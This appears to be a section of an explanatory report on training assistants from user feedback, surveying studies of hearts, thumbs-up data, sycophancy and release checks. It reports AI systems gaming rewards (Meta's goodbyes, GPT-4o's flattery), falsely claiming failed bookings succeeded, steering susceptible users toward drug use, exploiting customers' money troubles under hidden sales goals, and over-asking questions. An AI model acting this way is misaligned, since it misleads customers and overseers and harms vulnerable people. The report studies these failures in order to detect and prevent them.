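### Where the judgements came from

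In none of these five studies did a customer's behaviour serve as the reward.

| Study | Source of the speech | Source of the labels | Trained an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Live conversations, with the people's voices resynthesised | An AI judge and timing rules | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, dual-axis model | Mostly synthetic conversations, plus some recordings | Programs for synthetic speech, people for recordings | No |
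| Arora and colleagues | Recorded phone calls and generated responses | An AI judge and automatic measures | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, WavAlign | Spoken instructions from existing and purpose-built datasets | An AI judge | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Recordings and synthetic speech | The way the researchers made each pair | No |

Only the Moshi study started from live conversations, and even there people's reactions to a response were not supposed to affect its label. Mistral was instructed to judge each response by the turns before it, so a user sighing "never mind" after a slow answer was not meant to count.

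These studies therefore don't show whether training a commercial assistant on such rewards would make customers less likely to repeat themselves, talk over it or abandon a booking. An A/B test could measure all three if the device records timings. A company could also build preference pairs about interruptions from its own logs, without an AI judge. If a customer keeps talking after the assistant cuts in, the company can tell from the log when the request ended, and the preferred response is the same reply given at that later moment.

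Engineers would still have to decide how long the assistant should wait before replying, and an average reward can obscure how much more often it interrupts some customers than others. Suppose a tenth of customers often hesitate. If the assistant waits half a second, it cuts off 20% of their requests and 2% of everyone else's, or 3.8% overall. If it waits a full second, it cuts off 5% and 1%, or 1.4% overall, but every reply comes half a second later. If faster replies earn a higher reward, the shorter wait could score better even though one in five requests from hesitant customers would fail. The assistant could learn a separate waiting time for each customer, but none of these studies tried that.

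## How feedback is gamed or misread, and how to catch it

Rewarding fast replies can raise an assistant's score while hesitant customers get worse service. Other kinds of feedback can also mislead engineers, for three reasons that each need a different fix.

| What goes wrong | Mechanism | Documented case | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers misread the signal | It never meant what they assumed | Choosing responses that people would answer made a chatbot more controversial | The signal disagrees with reviewers even in old logs | Use another signal, or check the outcome directly |
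| The policy exploits the signal | Training finds an easier way to earn it than doing the job well | A chatbot trained on hearts said goodbye too often | The signal agreed with reviewers before training but not afterwards | Train on it less strongly, and limit losses elsewhere |
| Customers supply it in bad faith | Some people reward what they want the assistant to learn | People praised chatbots for going along with improper requests | The feedback comes from a few accounts or concerns one narrow topic | Cap each customer's influence, and never let votes decide safety rules |

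The first two failures often occur together, because a policy can exploit a signal only where the signal already measures good service imperfectly.

### Rewarding replies and long conversations

Pang and colleagues used BlenderBot to test several versions of the plausible assumption that people keep talking to a chatbot because they like it. The chatbot wrote 20 candidate responses at a time, and a classifier picked the one most likely to produce a given reaction. Crowd workers compared the picks with the original chatbot's responses, and GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behaviour.

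| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead over the original in comparisons | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the controversial responses may have provoked people into replying again. Each percentage seems to come from about 200 responses, so the rise from 17.0% to 24.5% could be due to chance.

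Rewarding long replies produced the responses crowd workers preferred by the widest margin, but more of them were unfriendly. A company that tested only for preference would have approved this version. Rewarding joyful replies reduced unfriendliness, but it could discourage a chatbot from discussing serious subjects.

Conversation length is an even worse reward for a voice assistant, because most customers want to get something done. The customer in the restaurant conversation spoke five times, but could have finished in three turns if the assistant had asked which Lyric and what time before searching. A reward for each customer turn would favour the assistant that searched near the wrong place.

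### Meta's live test of Love reactions

Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the reward model that predicts whether a message will get a Love reaction (a heart). Only the weight on Love reactions differed between versions, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

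Meta then randomly assigned its chatbot's users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
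| Follow-up questions at the end of a response | – | Roughly halved | Roughly halved |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, so the live test doesn't show whether people got worse answers. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both trained versions.

The aggressive version said goodbye several times in a row to a person typing gibberish. Han and colleagues did not see the moderate version repeat itself this way, but in one of their examples it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

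In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that remained true, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 points of the aggressive version's 28% gain. Farewells without the word "bye" may explain some more. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone, which was the most visible change. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Banning the word "bye" would leave most of the effect of this training in place.

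The way Meta combined the rewards may have made the goodbyes easier to learn. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a premature goodbye on a Love prompt apparently didn't lower the helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among responses that already score highly for helpfulness.

Dropping follow-up questions like "How can I help you further?" might suit a voice assistant, but one that has learned to wrap up conversations may also stop asking which Lyric a customer means.

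#### Could the gains be due to chance?

At the baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts bring 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would get 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. Han and colleagues divided the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{p_t-p_c}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac1N+\frac1N\right)}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the rate for a trained version, $p_c$ is the baseline rate, $\bar p$ is their average, and $N$ is the number of prompts for each version. For the moderate version, $z$ is 2.12 and the p-value is 0.034. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from less than 1% to about 19%. For the aggressive version, $z$ is 5.87 and the p-value is about four in a billion.

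This test treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised by user, and a user who likes giving hearts may give dozens. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's reactions.

Suppose each user sent 20 prompts and the correlation was 0.05. The variance would nearly double. The aggressive version's $z$ would fall to 4.20, so its 28% gain would still be convincing, but the moderate version's would fall to 1.52, and its 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.01 would put the moderate version just below the usual significance threshold. A voice company can avoid this problem by randomising households and calculating the margin of error from differences between households.

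### Too many questions in Beam

Training with simulated customers can teach a model to ask too many questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's first open-weight language model on tasks such as customer service. In some of these tasks, a simulated user withheld details until the model asked for them. The model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations.

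The scoring may have encouraged this. A task earned full credit if the result met every criterion and none otherwise, so the model could lose all credit by failing to ask for a necessary detail. Asking an extra question probably lowered its score little or not at all.

Reflection added two graders to the reward for ordinary conversations. One penalised unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions and the model's praise for its own answer. The other penalised the model for withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when it should have answered or by refusing without good reason. The company compared each grader's verdicts with human labels and gave more reliable verdicts more influence. It then multiplied the original reward by a factor from each grader. Reflection reports that the model then asked fewer needless questions, but gives no figures.

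Similar graders could misjudge a voice assistant. If a town has both a Lyric theatre and a Lyric bar, it is sensible for the assistant to ask which one a customer means, but a grader without that information might penalise the question. The grader would need access to the same catalogue as the assistant.

Engineers could measure how often a customer's answer to a question changes what the assistant does next. If 95% of customers who hear "Do you mean the Lyric theatre?" say yes, the question wastes most people's time. Counting questions would not have settled whether Meta's chatbot asked too few or Beam asked too many.

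### Thumbs-up data and sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change to the model had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes, including the use of memory and more recent data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data alone.

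OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

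In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as continued use can be much harder to model than hearts, partly because they may have little to do with any particular response.

#### How training amplifies a small bias

A reward model with a slight preference for agreement can produce a much more agreeable policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this happens. Suppose a customer says "The show at the Lyric starts at eight, right?" when it starts at seven thirty. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees. For the best policy under the usual training objective, the probability of agreeing changes by:

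$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree with the customer, $m_0$ is the same average over responses that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement 1 point and a correction 0.5. The new policy agrees 54% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 76% with $\beta=0.25$. If the reference policy had agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta=0.5$ would raise that to 2.7%. So training does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

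Comparing average rewards can fail to show that a reward encourages sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 0.6, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0.4 and the other 10% score 1.6, so agreement has a lower average of 0.52. A cautious run with $\beta=2$ slightly lowers the share of agreement, from 30% to 29.6%. In a stronger run with $\beta=0.5$, the few very high scores have more influence and the share rises to 36.5%. A cautious run can therefore look safe even though a stronger run with the same reward would increase sycophancy.

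Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by just enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the first example, the penalty would be 0.5 points. It should apply only when the customer is wrong, or the assistant will learn to argue with customers who are right. The method therefore needs a reliable way to recognise false beliefs, which are easy to identify when they concern a show's starting time but difficult when the customer wants advice about a relationship.

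Reflection uses a similar principle to predict which habits will spread during training. If a share $\pi$ of responses has some habit, and their scores are $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds of the habit grow at roughly:

$$2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast the model learns in training, and Reflection estimated it from one completed run. At the same $g$, a habit present in 20% of responses initially grows about 16 times as fast as one present in 1%. In a test on 318 runs, forecasts made this way correlated at 0.79 with actual gains in reward, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate. Before training on hearts or thumbs, engineers could score a few dozen groups of responses and check whether goodbyes, flattery or long lists have an advantage.

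### Susceptible customers

Even a policy that treats most people well can exploit a small minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in text conversations.

In one set of conversations, the model tried to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. During training, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, to talk people out of travelling, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Training a voice assistant on "thanks" creates the same incentive, because customers say it before they arrive at the restaurant and find out whether they have a table.

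In another set of simulations, users wanted help with personal problems. Only 2% of them were susceptible, meaning they gave positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged them to do things such as use drugs, while giving the others appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

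- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved some scores on standard safety tests.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming false successes but more often discouraged people from booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

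The experiment shows that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it would happen with real customers. The researchers designed the users' reactions to reward manipulation, and the descriptions of susceptible users usually implied that they were gullible. The result held without that hint, and other models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

Evidence from real conversations points the same way, though less directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million text conversations with Anthropic's Claude for interactions that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases were rare; for instance, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got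 a thumbs-up more often than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who give ratings may not be typical.

A company can also give an assistant a harmful aim without training it on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models hidden business goals in simulated customer chats. In one example, a customer says money is tight and asks whether to take a $150 airline voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's money problems as a reason to take the voucher.

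Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial trouble in this way. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the hidden goal, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. The hidden goal came from instructions rather than training, but rewarding sales during training could encourage the same tactics.

Customers may give good ratings to an assistant that harms them. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, the odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold when AI advisers had hidden objectives, but people still rated the advisers as helpful. AI judges aren't a dependable safeguard either. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, judges without special training detected exploitative replies with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability not covered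 in their training.

### Feedback given in bad faith

Some customers may deliberately teach the assistant something its owner doesn't want it to learn. In the clearest example so far, some people in the LMSYS conversations used praise to get a chatbot past its safety training. They were trying to influence their own conversations, but training on their praise would spread its effect to everyone.

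Han and colleagues describe Meta's feedback as occasionally adversarial, and they relied on a separate safety reward to limit its effect. That reward makes sense for safety rules, which shouldn't depend on user feedback, but it wouldn't stop someone from using feedback for commercial ends that look harmless.

Rare signals are the easiest to manipulate. Suppose an assistant suggests restaurants 10,000 times a month in one town, and customers praise 10 of those suggestions (0.1%). If a restaurant owner gets 20 friends to each praise the assistant once that month for suggesting her restaurant, the town's praise triples, and at least two-thirds of it is for her restaurant.

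Limiting each household to one vote per restaurant would stop one person from voting 200 times, but it wouldn't stop 20 people from voting once each. Engineers would also have to look for sudden bursts of praise and compare the praise with how often people keep their bookings. A good review, for instance, can also cause a burst of genuine praise, so reviewers should check a sample of the votes before discarding them.

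Williams and colleagues warn that people could intentionally or accidentally train a personalised assistant to behave harmfully only towards users who share their profile. Tests on typical customers would not trigger that behaviour.

### What more talking and buying would show

Amazon made Alexa+ widely available in the United States in February 2026. About a month later, Amazon executive Moz Thomas told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before. Compared with the classic version, he said, they were completing three times as many purchases and using it for recipes five times as much. He also said that use was still growing, whereas interest in new technology typically levels off after the initial excitement.

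Continued growth is some evidence that customers find Alexa+ useful, but use can also grow because customers need more attempts to get something done. Suppose a household completes ten tasks a week, which took 12 requests with the old assistant and takes 24 with the new one because it asks more questions and makes more mistakes. The household's use has doubled, but it still completes only ten tasks.

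The purchase figure has similar problems. Suppose a household's orders through Alexa rise from one a month to three. If the household would have placed one of the two extra orders in Amazon's app anyway and returns the other, it has gained little from the change.

Thomas did not say whether Amazon compared randomly chosen customers. People who start using a new assistant early may already shop more. To show that Alexa+ serves customers better, Amazon would need to assign similar households at random to the old and new assistants and compare:

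- how many tasks they complete, how long each one takes and how often they have to repeat or correct themselves
- how often they cancel orders, return purchases or dispute charges
- how much they buy from Amazon in total, including through its app and website
- whether they are still glad of the purchase or booking a few weeks later
- whether any group, such as older customers or people with speech impairments, does worse.

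Amazon would value higher sales even if customers were no better off. Engineers should therefore exclude sales from the measure of service quality, or a successful sales tactic will look like an improvement in the assistant.

### A release procedure

Before training, engineers should set minimum scores for helpfulness and safety instead of adding everything into one total. Suppose one response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for Love, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 0.65 and 0.69, so the less helpful response wins. A minimum helpfulness of 0.75 rules it out. As a training objective, this becomes:

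$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{feedback}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[H]\ge h,\;\;\mathbb{E}[S]\ge s$$

Here $H$ and $S$ are the helpfulness and safety scores, and $h$ and $s$ are their minimum averages. Each kind of request needs its own minimums, or better weather reports could offset worse bookings. This approach misses anything the scores don't measure. If the helpfulness model can't detect whether a booking exists, a confident false confirmation will pass.

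During training, a separate grader that doesn't supply the reward can show when the policy has started to exploit the grader that does. In Reflection's first attempt at training on conversation quality, scores from a separate judge rose early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. The company also collected new human ratings every two weeks, and the qualities that best predicted people's preferences changed as the model changed. At first people mostly preferred answers that covered everything, but later they cared more about answers that stayed focused.

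Reflection's judge predicted that the final model would beat a rival in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. But a separate grader can make the same mistakes as the reward model, such as failing to recognise what a correction adds, which is difficult for AI judges. The grader also becomes less independent each time engineers use it to choose between versions, because they may pick one that just happens to score well with it. Keeping a final set of conversations that nobody has used for these choices reduces this problem.

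Before release, reviewers should check random conversations in which nobody complained, since complaints can fall without any reduction in defects. They need records of what the assistant did as well as what it said, because a transcript in which the assistant falsely confirms a booking and the customer says "thanks" looks like a successful booking. A random audit can still miss rare harms. If reviewers find no serious faults in 300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

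Engineers can check for targeting by adapting Jiang and colleagues' method of pairing messages that differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Suppose the old assistant pushes an expensive option on 12% of simulated customers with little money and 11% of the others, while the new one does so on 30% and 15%. The rate rises by 18 points for customers with little money and 4 points for the others, so the gap between the groups widens by 14 points, which shows that the new version targets customers with little money more.

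Such tests miss vulnerabilities that nobody thought to include. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If engineers run 20 independent tests with a 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference even when none exists. They should therefore repeat any test with a worrying result on new conversations before acting on it.

Tests with people can show whether the assistant's tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Both are necessary, because a study of 10,101 people that Jiang and colleagues cite found that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well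 it succeeds.

The first live test should be small and measure completed tasks and later cancellations as well as praise. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, and will consider testers' impressions as well as numbers. This policy would have given more weight to the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, though experts can also reject a change just because they dislike the style.

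After release, a small random group of households should keep the old version for several months so engineers can see effects that a two-week test misses, such as novelty wearing off or customers gradually giving up on bookings. If 100,000 households stay on the old version and 2% of them stop using it each month, the margin of error on that rate is about 0.09 points. The comparison won't show faults that both versions share. It also becomes less fair as outside services change and the old version falls behind, and engineers must still fix security problems in both.

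Finally, the company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the new version, such as more than one in 10,000 booking confirmations being false, or audited defects rising by more than a point for any large group. Thresholds work only for problems that someone measures, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release checks. If engineers check a threshold every day, they need a stricter statistical test, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely.

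After engineers roll back the model, its conversations stay in the log. If the model falsely confirmed bookings and customers said "thanks", the next round of training could reward the same behaviour, much as Alexa's own rewrites distorted the logs it learned from. Engineers should keep that feedback out of the training data until they have checked the bookings against the restaurants' records.
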